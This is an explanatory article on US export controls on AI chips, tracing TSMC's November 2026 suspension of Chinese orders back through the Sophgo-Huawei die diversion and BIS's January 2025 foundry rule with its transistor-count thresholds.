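# TSMC's November 2026 suspension of Chinese chip orders and the foundry route to AI processors

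## How AI chips are made and why US rules reach a factory in Taiwan

In November 2026 Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, halted some Chinese customers' orders for chips at 16 nanometres and below, according to two unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). A US export rule that took effect on November 19 had removed the procedure that let those customers order such chips without a US licence.

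The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the rule as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its official summary starts with foreign data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies and lists the change for chip factories third. (It also uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", because an executive order replaced the older term.) Understanding how such a rule could stop work in Taiwan for customers in China requires some knowledge of how AI processors are made.

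### From a design to a finished processor

An AI processor usually passes through several companies. The first is the chip designer, which hires a manufacturer to make its chips. Nvidia and AMD in the United States work this way, and so do many of the Chinese companies that hope to replace Nvidia's products. The designer's engineers describe in code what the chip should compute. Software translates that description into a network of logic gates, and then into a layout, which specifies the exact shapes needed on each layer of the chip. The designer sends out the layout as a file, often in a format called GDS.

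The file goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others (a "front-end fabricator" in US rules). The foundry turns the layout into masks, patterned plates that a machine uses to project each layer's shapes onto a silicon wafer. It then builds up the circuit by repeatedly depositing material, exposing it to light and etching it. The whole process has hundreds of steps and commonly takes months. A saw then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, and a finished chip may hold several of them. A standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, yields only a few dozen of the largest AI dies, some of them faulty.

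A bare die can't be used until someone mounts it on a base, adds external electrical connections and tests it. The foundry may do this packaging itself or leave it to an outside company, known as an OSAT ("outsourced semiconductor assembly and test"). The two businesses overlap. The list of approved packaging companies that BIS (2025) published with its foundry rule in January 2025 includes specialists such as ASE and Amkor, as well as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which also run foundries.

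This division of labour limits what a foundry knows about the chips it makes. BIS gives the example of a customer who orders a die that looks modest, then hires a packaging company to build it into something powerful enough to need a licence. Even a foundry that does the packaging may have signed a contract that forbids it to analyse the design file, and BIS concedes that the file is a poor guide to performance anyway. BIS responded in January 2025 with a presumption that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless a listed exception applies.

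### What the nanometres stand for

A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named in nanometres (nm). The number once roughly matched a length on the transistor, but it has long been just a label, and a 7 nm chip need not have any part that measures 7 nm. A smaller number still means denser transistors that use less energy each time they switch.

Density is the more useful quantity, and BIS uses it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a February correction to the control list, lets a foundry estimate the transistors on a die by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process fits 100 million, a die of 600 square millimetres has room for 60 billion transistors. On an older process with a quarter of that density, a die of the same size has room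 for 15 billion.

BIS's "16/14 nanometers" threshold has a physical basis. Around that generation, manufacturers replaced flat (planar) transistors with ones in which current runs through a raised fin with the control electrode wrapped around it, which reduces leakage. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, calls 16 nm and 14 nm "decade-old" nodes and lists phones, televisions and cars among the products at risk.

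Most leading AI chips are made at 7 nm or smaller, according to The Straits Times. AI models run mostly on multiplications and additions, which a processor can carry out in parallel on thousands of small arithmetic units. Adding units makes a chip faster, but their number is limited by die size and heat. The machine that projects the masks can expose only about 850 square millimetres at a time, which caps the size of a die, and every unit gives off heat. A denser node eases both limits because more units fit in the same area and each operation uses less energy.

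A processor's arithmetic units need a steady supply of data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory placed beside the processor, which supplies data much faster than ordinary memory. The think tank IAPS, in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, explains that faster memory makes it possible to train larger models and to use chips more efficiently. According to *BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre services company Introl, Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, can read 4.8 trillion bytes a second from it, and can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At those rates, the processor has to perform about 206 operations on every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy, so the supply of data is tight even with HBM.

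Some workloads fall far short of that. When a language model writes an answer for a single user, each stored number it reads from memory takes up two bytes and is used for one multiplication and one addition, so the ratio is about one operation per byte. Operators raise the ratio by serving many users together, but memory speed remains a constraint that adding transistors can't remove. BIS also controls HBM separately, having added it to the list in December 2024. A memory stack that delivers more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre generally needs a licence for China, even without a processor attached.

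Connecting HBM to a processor takes more fine, short wires than an ordinary package can carry. Advanced packaging joins several dies and memory stacks closely in one unit, often on a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring. It also lets designers get around the cap on die size by spreading one processor over several dies. The dies can come from different nodes. For example, AMD lists both TSMC's 5 nm and 6 nm processes for its MI300A, which combines general-purpose and graphics cores.

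### Why a design cannot simply go to another foundry

A designer turned away by one foundry could reuse most of the code that describes the chip's logic at another, but would have to redo the layout.

Each foundry gives its customers a design kit for each of its processes. The kit contains rules for the width and spacing of the shapes on the chip, electrical models of the transistors, and libraries of small ready-made circuits drawn only for that process. Designers also buy larger blocks, such as the circuits that connect to HBM, which the supplier has laid out and tested for a particular process. Two foundries' 7 nm processes have different rules and transistors, so signals take different times to cross the chip, and a circuit that works on one process may fail on the other.

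A designer that changes foundries has to redraw the layout, repeat the timing and power checks, license new versions of the purchased blocks, pay for new masks and wait for trial wafers. For a large processor, this commonly takes a year or more. The same is true of a move between nodes at one foundry, such as the move to the older 28 nm or 40 nm nodes that TSMC now generally offers the affected Chinese customers. In that case, the design also no longer fits in its original area. A designer that moves to SMIC, China's largest foundry, has to redesign the chip even if SMIC has spare capacity.

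### Why a Taiwanese company obeys US export law

The US Export Administration Regulations apply to goods in the United States and to American goods anywhere. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out their scope, they also apply to foreign goods when controlled American content exceeds a set share of the value, 25 per cent for most destinations. A die that TSMC makes in Taiwan to a Chinese design could easily contain no American parts. The foreign direct product rule still covers it, because that rule extends export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools, whatever the goods contain.

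The version of the foreign-direct product rule that covers AI chips has two conditions, one of which concerns the product. The chip must fall under the control-list entries for advanced computing, and it must either be the direct product of certain US technology or software or come from a plant with a "major component" that is. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* defines a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A single essential machine built on the listed US technology can therefore bring a factory's AI chips under US jurisdiction, even if a non-US company made the machine.

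The other condition, on destination, excludes almost nothing, because the maker need only know that the chip is going to "any location worldwide". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule keeps this worldwide scope. A further clause covers technology that a company headquartered in China develops for the production of a mask, wafer or die. The manufacturing data for a Chinese designer's AI chip can therefore also come under US jurisdiction, if the designer produced the data with the listed American software.

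The method predates BIS's controls on AI chips. BIS first designed a version for a single company, Huawei, and in 2022 applied the same approach to other Chinese organisations that it linked to advanced computing, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

BIS said in its January 2025 rule that the production of advanced chips "requires U.S. technology, software, and tools". If that is right, TSMC has no practical way to escape the US rules by doing without American tools. In the November 2026 rule, BIS mentions temporary export prohibitions for foreign persons involved in evasion, as well as placement on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties that cannot receive specified goods without a licence. A foundry under such a ban would risk losing machines, spare parts and software that it needs for all its customers, including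 Nvidia and AMD. TSMC told Reuters that it "is aware of and will comply with" the new regulations as applicable.

Whether a chip under US jurisdiction needs a licence depends on what the chip is and who will receive it. BIS warns in Part 734 against confusing jurisdiction with a licence requirement. For recipients, the important category is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, which for export purposes includes Hong Kong; the rules name Macau separately. Advanced AI chips need a licence if they are going to an address in D:5 or Macau, or to any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, there. A Chinese group therefore can't avoid the requirement by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

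### Which chips count

BIS first controlled AI chip exports in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which required licences for advanced processors bound for China and for a range of items bound for Chinese supercomputers. The new entry covered only chips that combined great computing power with connections to other chips running at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. A designer could avoid the control by slowing the connections. BIS later said it had learned that certain uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models. In October 2023, a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old criteria with two simpler paragraphs based on computing power and how densely a chip packs it. The 2023 rule also extended the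 licence requirement to further groups of countries, added 13 Chinese entities to the Entity List, and listed a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign for foundries.

The first of those two paragraphs is 3A090.a, the control-list entry for the most powerful AI chips. It measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

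MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Makers' data sheets already count both, so one can usually multiply the advertised number of operations by the bit length of the numbers without doubling it. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. If it has several processing units, their results are added together.

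In the text that BIS published in February 2025, a chip falls under 3A090.a if it meets either of these tests:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more

These thresholds still appear to be in force. BIS (2026) used the same definition of TPP when it revised its licensing policy in January, and Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November 2026 rule includes none to the thresholds.

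The H200, for example, has a peak rate of 989.5 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the first threshold. The older H100 has practically the same peak rate and TPP, and differs chiefly in its memory. AMD's MI300A performs 980.6 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, for a TPP of about 15,690. At 8 bits it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the TPP hardly changes. AMD also advertises double that 8-bit rate for data with zeros in a regular pattern, which the chip can skip. That rate would give a TPP above 31,000, but BIS counts only the rate for dense data, where the chip skips no zeros.

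Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres, counting only dies with non-planar transistors. At a TPP of 1,600, a chip reaches a density of 5.92 if its logic covers about 270 square millimetres or less. At a TPP just under 4,800, the limit is about 811 square millimetres, close to the largest die a foundry can print. The second test therefore covers small, efficient processors that a buyer could link in large numbers to do the work of bigger ones. Paragraph 3A090.b covers weaker or less dense data-centre chips, which also need a licence for China. Both paragraphs exclude chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, which exempts most processors for phones and cars.

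A Chinese designer whose chip falls under 3A090.a is unlikely to get a licence. BIS reviews most such applications under a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). A January 2026 exception allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, including the H200. But it covers commercially available products exported from the United States, so it is little help to a company that wants a factory in Taiwan to make its own design. Such a company has a strong incentive to keep its chip under the thresholds, or to tell the foundry falsely that the chip is under them.

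## Huawei, Sophgo and the November 2024 order to TSMC

Since 2020, TSMC has needed a US licence to make almost any chip for Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones. To get a chip made without one, Huawei would have had to hide from TSMC that it was the customer, as well as the chip's performance.

The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 over fears that Beijing could use the company's technology for spying, which Huawei denies. The listing alone didn't stop TSMC from supplying Huawei, because the dies it made in Taiwan stayed outside US jurisdiction until Washington issued a Huawei-specific foreign direct product rule in 2020. TSMC then stopped taking new orders from Huawei (Fortune, 2024). It says it has supplied nothing to the company since mid-September 2020.

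Huawei continued to sell AI processors under the name Ascend. It released the Ascend 910B in 2022, and two years later The Star's *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of chips for AI to China* still described it as the most advanced AI chip available from a Chinese company. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls it a "common misconception" that even the later 910C is made in China, although the Chinese foundry SMIC seemed the obvious manufacturer once Huawei could no longer use TSMC.

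### A TSMC die in a Huawei processor

The first public evidence that TSMC had made the dies came from TechInsights, an Ottawa firm that takes electronic products apart and photographs and measures the dies in their chips under microscopes. Foundries' processes differ in the size and spacing of transistors and wires, so analysts can usually tell from the measurements which foundry made a chip. On October 9, 2024, according to Asia Times, TechInsights reported on a 910B it had found on a Huawei Atlas 300T A2, a card for training AI models. Bloomberg reported on October 22 that TSMC had made the processor.

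By then TSMC had already stopped shipping to a customer whose chips Huawei had obtained, and had notified the US and Taiwanese authorities. TSMC found out on October 11 that Huawei had the chips, according to an unnamed Taiwanese official quoted in Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). The dates suggest that TechInsights' work prompted the discovery. Taiwan's economic ministry said that TSMC had not named the customer, but described it as "an old client" from before the 2020 deadline.

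Reuters' sources named Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and said TSMC had suspended shipments to it after a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in the 910B. Asia Times describes Sophgo as a unit of Bitmain, which supplies bitcoin-mining equipment, and reports that both companies denied any business relationship with Huawei. Sophgo also said it had given TSMC evidence that it "has nothing to do with the Huawei investigation", according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

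Huawei issued a narrower denial, telling Bloomberg that it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the US amended its restrictions in 2020. That could be literally true if another company placed the orders. heise online reports that Huawei also denied ever bringing the 910B to market, which is hard to reconcile with TechInsights finding one on a Huawei card.

In its annual report for 2025, TSMC describes the product it reported to the authorities as "one type of its customer's chip", which might have reached a restricted entity. This description connects the die found in Huawei's 910B to another customer's order. It points away from the more innocent explanation that the 910B contained old stock. Huawei was a TSMC customer until 2020 and, according to the think tank IFP, stockpiled dies before controls took effect. Unnamed sources first identified the other customer as Sophgo, and US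 lawmakers have since repeated this as fact.

### What TSMC could see

John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote in an August letter to the head of BIS that Sophgo ordered wafers "as if they were their own products" and then diverted them to Huawei. He added that before January 2025, Chinese companies and their front companies "could simply lie" to a foundry about a chip's specifications and its final user.

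Lying was easy because a foundry deals only with the designer that places the order and any packaging company the designer chooses. Huawei didn't need to appear at any step. A large AI die wouldn't have looked out of place among Sophgo's orders, since Sophgo specialised in AI chips and had probably been a customer for years. That made it better cover than an empty company. Senator Elizabeth Warren calls the intermediary a "shell entity" in a July letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), but that term usually means a company with no real business and fits Sophgo poorly.

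TSMC may also have been unable to see how the dies were packaged. Moolenaar describes the exports that supplied Huawei as unpackaged dies. If that is right, someone else mounted them beside their memory, and TSMC didn't handle the finished processor.

TSMC similarly defends itself in its annual report by arguing that a foundry's place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final product, and that foundries may be unable to verify the performance figures on which export controls depend. BIS has conceded much of this. However, it had already told foundries in its October 2023 rule to be wary of very large chips with HBM, and Moolenaar dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024, so at least some of them may have come after the warning. Neither TSMC nor BIS has published what Sophgo declared about the chip or what TSMC asked, so outsiders can't tell whether TSMC missed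 signs that it should have noticed. According to The Straits Times, TSMC's November 2026 guidance requires closer checks of customers' owners, packaging providers and shipping routes.

Even if TSMC did not know about Huawei's involvement, it could still have broken the law. Moolenaar calls the dies "controlled". If that is right, TSMC needed a licence to send them to any company in China, including Sophgo. TSMC acknowledges in its annual report that the authorities could find it in violation if it ships a customer's product without authorisation and the product turns out to be controlled.

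### How many dies Huawei obtained

Published estimates range from two million to about three million dies. The lower figure comes from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B logic dies and that Huawei now had all of them, according to a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis, in its study of Huawei's production, estimates more than 2.9 million. In a December 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar cited a Reuters report for a figure of "nearly three million chips".

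The headline figures often mix up dies and finished processors. A 910B contains one of these dies and a 910C contains two. Two million dies would be enough for two million 910Bs or one million 910Cs, and 2.9 million for 1.45 million 910Cs. The real output would be lower, because some dies fail during packaging and every processor also needs HBM.

SemiAnalysis also estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, or about $170 for each of the 2.9 million dies. If a wafer cost about $10,000, a common industry estimate for 7 nm, TSMC would have had to get about 58 usable dies from each one, which is plausible for a large processor. The two figures are therefore consistent, but both come from SemiAnalysis. CSIS got its figure separately, from unnamed officials. IFP has a broader estimate, that TSMC made more than three million advanced dies directly for Chinese companies'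 AI efforts. It can't be used to check either number, because IFP says that only some of that production broke US rules.

Later teardowns support the view that Huawei relied heavily on this stock. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. In October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had opened several 910Cs and found TSMC dies, along with an older generation of HBM and other parts from Samsung and SK Hynix. Moolenaar's 2026 letter dates the discovery of TSMC dies in both the 910B and the 910C to October 2024, but at that point TechInsights had analysed only the 910B.

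SemiAnalysis says TSMC made the dies in every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired, and concludes that the "vast majority" of both models used TSMC dies. A few opened processors can't establish the exact share, since SMIC could have supplied batches that nobody examined. But if SMIC's dies had been common, one would probably have turned up.

A teardown shows who made a die but not when the foundry shipped it. SemiAnalysis had mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still receiving wafers after the Sophgo affair. TSMC responded to the 910C findings by saying that the processor was made with the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024 and "not with a more recently manufactured die", according to Notebookcheck. If TSMC is right, Huawei was still building its best processors in 2025 from dies it had obtained before TSMC cut off Sophgo. New restrictions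 on TSMC could not recover those dies, but they could force Huawei to rely on SMIC for new ones.

### The letter of November 2024

After TSMC stopped supplying one customer, the Commerce Department required it to stop supplying many more. The department sent TSMC a letter restricting exports to China of certain chips at 7 nm or below, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report carried by The Star. The restrictions covered chips for AI accelerators and graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of processor that runs much AI software. TSMC told the affected clients that it would suspend shipments from November 11.

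Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. US export regulations allow BIS to impose a licence requirement on a particular company by informing it directly. A general rule takes much longer because officials must draft it, consult other departments and publish it. In 2022 the department used such letters to restrict AI chip exports by Nvidia and AMD, and sales of chipmaking machines by Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. It later turned those restrictions into rules that applied to other companies too.

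Speed mattered to the department in November 2024 because it didn't know whether other TSMC customers were also passing dies to Huawei, and a halt gave it time to find out. Its planned updates to the rules on China were running late, and Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, so it was unclear which administration would finish them. However, a letter binds only the company that receives it. BIS also doesn't normally publish these letters, so everything known about this one comes from people who had seen it or heard about it.

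Their accounts differ on how much the letter covered. The Star's source described a restriction on AI chips and GPUs. Wu reports in the technology outlet TechNode that TSMC's email to its customers suspended *all* chips at 7 nm and below for customers in the AI and GPU business. A company that designs both AI processors and phone chips could keep ordering the phone chips under the first description, but would lose both under the second.

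Asia Times, drawing on the Chinese trade site Jiwei, reported that TSMC could still supply 7 nm chips for phones and cars. But Asia Times also listed the carmakers Nio and Xiaopeng, along with Alibaba's and Baidu's chip units, among the Chinese designers that used TSMC for AI chips and GPUs. Chips that help drive cars also run AI models, so it would have been difficult to separate "car" chips from "AI" chips.

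Nover's *The US tells TSMC to cut off China* gives the broadest account, reporting that the restriction applied to all chips at 7 nm or smaller and that TSMC would lose "all Chinese sales". The second claim is almost certainly wrong, because TSMC's sales to China, about 11 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2024, included products from older nodes, which none of the other accounts says the letter covered.

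Accounts of the suspension may differ partly because some describe what Washington wanted and others what TSMC did. Wu cites a report by the Chinese outlet Icsmart that Washington wanted to bar Chinese companies from all TSMC production at 7 nm and below, while TSMC was trying to limit the restriction to companies involved in AI. A TSMC insider told Icsmart that negotiations were still going on and that the suspension was temporary. Reuters' source, Jiwei and TSMC's reported email all support the narrower version, limited to AI and GPU work.

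Even that version affected companies that had followed the rules. The letter apparently applied based on a chip's node and purpose, not the performance thresholds of 3A090.a. According to Jiwei, designers would have to wait for detailed shipping rules and then apply for licences, even for AI chips and GPUs that didn't violate US export rules. Legally, this was a licence requirement, not a ban, and Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Nover that US suppliers wanting to sell to Chinese buyers sometimes got approval. But for designers with chips in production, the immediate effect was a halt. In January 2025, BIS replaced this emergency measure with a rule for all foundries, which gave some designers a way to obtain chips again.

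### An investigation without a known penalty

The Information, a technology news site, first reported the US investigation in October 2024, before the public knew of the die in the 910B. The Commerce Department was examining whether TSMC had "knowingly or unknowingly" produced chips for Huawei, according to GZERO Media's *US takes a close look at TSMC and Huawei*. Later that month, TSMC said it was "not aware" of being the subject of any investigation.

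By April 2025 the possible cost to TSMC was public. Cao (2025), in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, relayed a Reuters report in which two unnamed people said TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. They said the department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo, and it was unclear how or when the matter would end. According to Taiwan News, one source said the sum could be that large because US regulations allow a penalty of up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction.

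Doubling SemiAnalysis's estimate of $500 million gives exactly $1 billion, but this may not be independent confirmation, because SemiAnalysis may have worked backwards from the penalty. It published its estimate eight days after the Reuters report and mentioned the $1 billion in the same passage.

Several writers have since described the possible fine as real. SemiAnalysis wrote that TSMC "is being fined", and Notebookcheck later wrote that it had been fined. In his December 2025 letter, Moolenaar praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable", but he cited only the Reuters report of a possible penalty. In August 2026 he wrote that TSMC "now faces a potential $1 billion penalty", which suggests that the case was still open.

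TSMC's disclosures also suggest that the case is still open. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC wrote that it had notified the authorities in October 2024 and had been cooperating with their requests for information since then. The 2025 report repeats this almost word for word and mentions no settlement. In a joint statement in November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) cited record penalties in export-control cases and charges against 17 people accused of smuggling chips, but didn't mention TSMC. The statement was about a different investigation, into the Singaporean company Megaspeed, so the omission is weak evidence on its own, though it would be odd to leave a $1 billion settlement out of a list of successes. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a US penalty against TSMC over the Sophgo orders.

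If TSMC is penalized, the penalty could be well below the maximum. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (Morales, 2026) reports a settlement by the German company over goods and software it sold to Huawei between 2020 and 2024. Bosch's penalty was half the value of the sales. At the same ratio, $500 million of wafers would cost TSMC $250 million. The comparison is rough, because BIS also considers how serious a violation was and whether the company reported it. TSMC did notify the authorities, but the goods in its case were AI processors, which the US has tried especially hard to keep from Huawei.

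## The January 2025 foundry rule and the route it left open

On January 15, 2025, two months after the Commerce Department's letter to TSMC, BIS released two rules, announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025). One added 16 organisations, including Sophgo, to the Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore. The other covered foundries in general. It barred them from shipping an advanced chip solely on the customer's word that it was harmless, but let them ship without a licence under conditions that some Chinese designers could meet. The foundry rule took effect on January 16, and companies had to comply from January 31.

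### The trouble with the 50-billion warning sign

Before the January 2025 rule, foundries relied mainly on what customers told them and on a "red flag" that BIS issued in October 2023 for the combination of HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. An exporter that encounters a red flag must investigate and, if doubts remain, should ask BIS for guidance or apply for a licence.

By January 2025 BIS had concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also reach the 3A090.a thresholds, and the warning sign did not cover those chips. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800. Half an H100 would have 40 billion transistors, below the 50 billion figure, but its TPP would be roughly 7,900, well above the threshold of 4,800.

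WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the result was a circumvention risk, because foundries struggled to work out how US law classified the chips they were making. BIS wrote that the risk was "not hypothetical" and cited persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

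BIS decided to rely on facts that a customer can't easily misstate. A foundry always knows the node, because it runs the process. The number of transistors in the finished product is harder to determine, but the foundry and the packaging company can do it together.

### What a foundry had to presume

The rule covers logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export one must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is a data-centre product. A foundry can't use the exemption for most phone and car processors until it overcomes the presumption that they are data-centre products.

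A foundry that failed to overcome it had to treat the chip as a 3A090.a item in every respect. For a Chinese customer, that meant a licence application that BIS would probably refuse. The requirement applied worldwide, so the foundry needed a way to overcome the presumption even for a customer in Germany. (The January text accidentally left 3A090.a out of the worldwide requirement, and BIS corrected the mistake in February.)

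CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the change as an expansion of the controls from chips with 50 billion transistors and HBM to chips with around 30 to 40 billion. That is a fair account of the practical effect, but the 50 billion figure had only been a warning sign, and the performance thresholds in 3A090.a did not change. BIS changed the burden of proof. A foundry could previously ship unless it had a reason for doubt, but it now needed one of three specified grounds to ship without a licence.

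The presumption binds only foundries and packaging companies, so a distributor that resells a finished chip can classify it in the normal way. It also doesn't apply to finished computers. BIS expected the rule to matter mostly when a foundry sends chips to a designer or a packaging company.

### Designers whose word was enough

If the chip's designer is on BIS's approved list, one way for the foundry to overcome the presumption is to accept a data sheet or similar statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the 3A090.a thresholds. This route is open regardless of how many transistors the chip has.

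The first list had 33 companies. It included Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, as well as the aircraft maker Boeing and the payments company Block. Several were from outside the United States, including MediaTek of Taiwan, Infineon of Germany and Sony of Japan. A committee of US agencies decides on further applications, based on the applicant's record on export controls, its ability to prevent diversion and the controls in its home country. Applicants must also agree to let US officials inspect their premises.

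BIS gave the same privilege to a larger group of "authorised" designers, which it had not vetted individually. These were companies with headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, which cover most of Europe and allies such as Japan and South Korea. In return, the foundry had to report to BIS every quarter on the controlled or presumptively controlled chips it sold them, and complete a questionnaire about each designer. Some questions could expose a crude front company, such as whether the designer lacked a website, ordered more chips than its size would explain, or named a freight forwarder as the final destination. Others covered overpayment and managers who also worked for companies on US restriction lists.

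Authorised status was meant to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer would keep it only by applying for the approved list, and for at most 180 days after applying. Six days before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to December 31, 2026. BIS said designers needed more time to apply and the agency needed more time to process applications. It expected the extension to bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. A company that applied on the last day of 2026 could remain authorised until late June 2027.

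None of this helped Chinese designers, because a company can't be approved or authorised if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS explained that such companies might come under "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries to obtain restricted chips.

### The attestation route

The other two ways to overcome the presumption depend on who packages the chip. A foundry that packages the die itself, at a site outside Macau and the D:5 countries, can certify that the finished chip has few enough transistors. Or an approved packaging company can package the die and certify this. Neither provision restricts the designer's nationality, so a designer in Shanghai could use this attestation route, as could one in Singapore or Israel, which are outside Country Groups A:1 and A:5.

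The finished chip had to meet one of these limits:

- fewer than 30 billion transistors, with or without HBM
- fewer than 35 billion transistors and no HBM, for exports completed in 2027
- fewer than 40 billion transistors and no HBM, for exports completed in 2029 or later

BIS left 2028 out of its schedule of transistor limits. Read literally, the rule would raise the limit for a chip without HBM to 35 billion transistors, lower it to 30 billion in 2028 and then raise it to 40 billion, which BIS can hardly have intended. The February correction repeated this omission and a more serious error in a later paragraph of the same note, which requires foundries to presume that chips *below* the limits are controlled. In its explanation of the rule, BIS applied the presumption to chips that exceed the limits, and only that version makes sense alongside the attestations.

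The list also shows that the limit was the same with or without HBM in 2025 and 2026. This gave Chinese designers an opportunity, because the licence requirement for HBM stacks doesn't cover memory already packaged with a chip whose main function is processing. A Chinese designer that couldn't import the memory by itself could still have a foreign company attach it to a processor within the limit.

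TSMC was one of the 24 packaging companies BIS approved, so it could give the certificate either as the foundry or as an approved packaging company. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET were ineligible for the same reason that Chinese designers were.

BIS trusted these certificates because a packaging company knows which dies are in the package. BIS considered a chip below the limits "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip, and it wanted to exempt many low-risk transactions from licensing. Because both attestations concern a finished package, the rule would also have required TSMC to get a licence before sending bare 7 nm dies straight to a customer like Sophgo, the kind of shipment that reportedly supplied Huawei.

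### How to count the transistors

Counting billions of transistors is less laborious than it sounds, because BIS accepts the estimate based on density and area:

approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

Common industry estimates of transistor density are about 91 million per square millimetre for TSMC's original 7 nm process and about 29 million for its 16 nm process. At 7 nm, a die therefore reaches 30 billion transistors at about 330 square millimetres (30,000 ÷ 91). The table gives the die area that reaches each limit at each node.

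| Node | Assumed density per mm² | 30 billion | 35 billion | 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 91 million | 330 mm² | 385 mm² | 440 mm² |
| 16 nm | 29 million | 1,034 mm² | 1,207 mm² | 1,379 mm² |

The largest possible 16 nm die, about 850 square millimetres, holds only about 25 billion transistors, so any chip with a single 16 nm die passes automatically.

BIS counts the transistors on all the advanced logic dies in a package together, so splitting a processor into several dies doesn't avoid the limit. A 200-square-millimetre die made at 7 nm has about 18 billion transistors, so two in one package have about 36 billion and exceed the limit. Memory dies don't count, and neither do logic dies with flat transistors from older nodes. A designer could therefore free up some of the allowance by moving simpler functions, such as external connections, to a separate 28 nm die.

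The formula usually gives too high a figure, since no real chip is packed to the maximum density everywhere. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes at 7 nm, has about 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, or 66 million per square millimetre. For borderline cases, BIS lets the foundry or packaging company use design software to count the transistors in the layout file instead. At the A100's average density, a die would reach 30 billion transistors at about 450 square millimetres, so a designer willing to have its layout examined could go well above 330 square millimetres at 7 nm.

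### How powerful the chip could be

A low transistor count removed only the presumption, so a chip that actually met the 3A090.a thresholds still needed a licence. 3A090.b set lower limits for data-centre chips, including one that covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2. To stay under that density at a TPP of 1,600, a chip needs more than 500 square millimetres of logic. At 7 nm, that area holds over 45 billion transistors by the formula, and about 33 billion even at the A100's average density.

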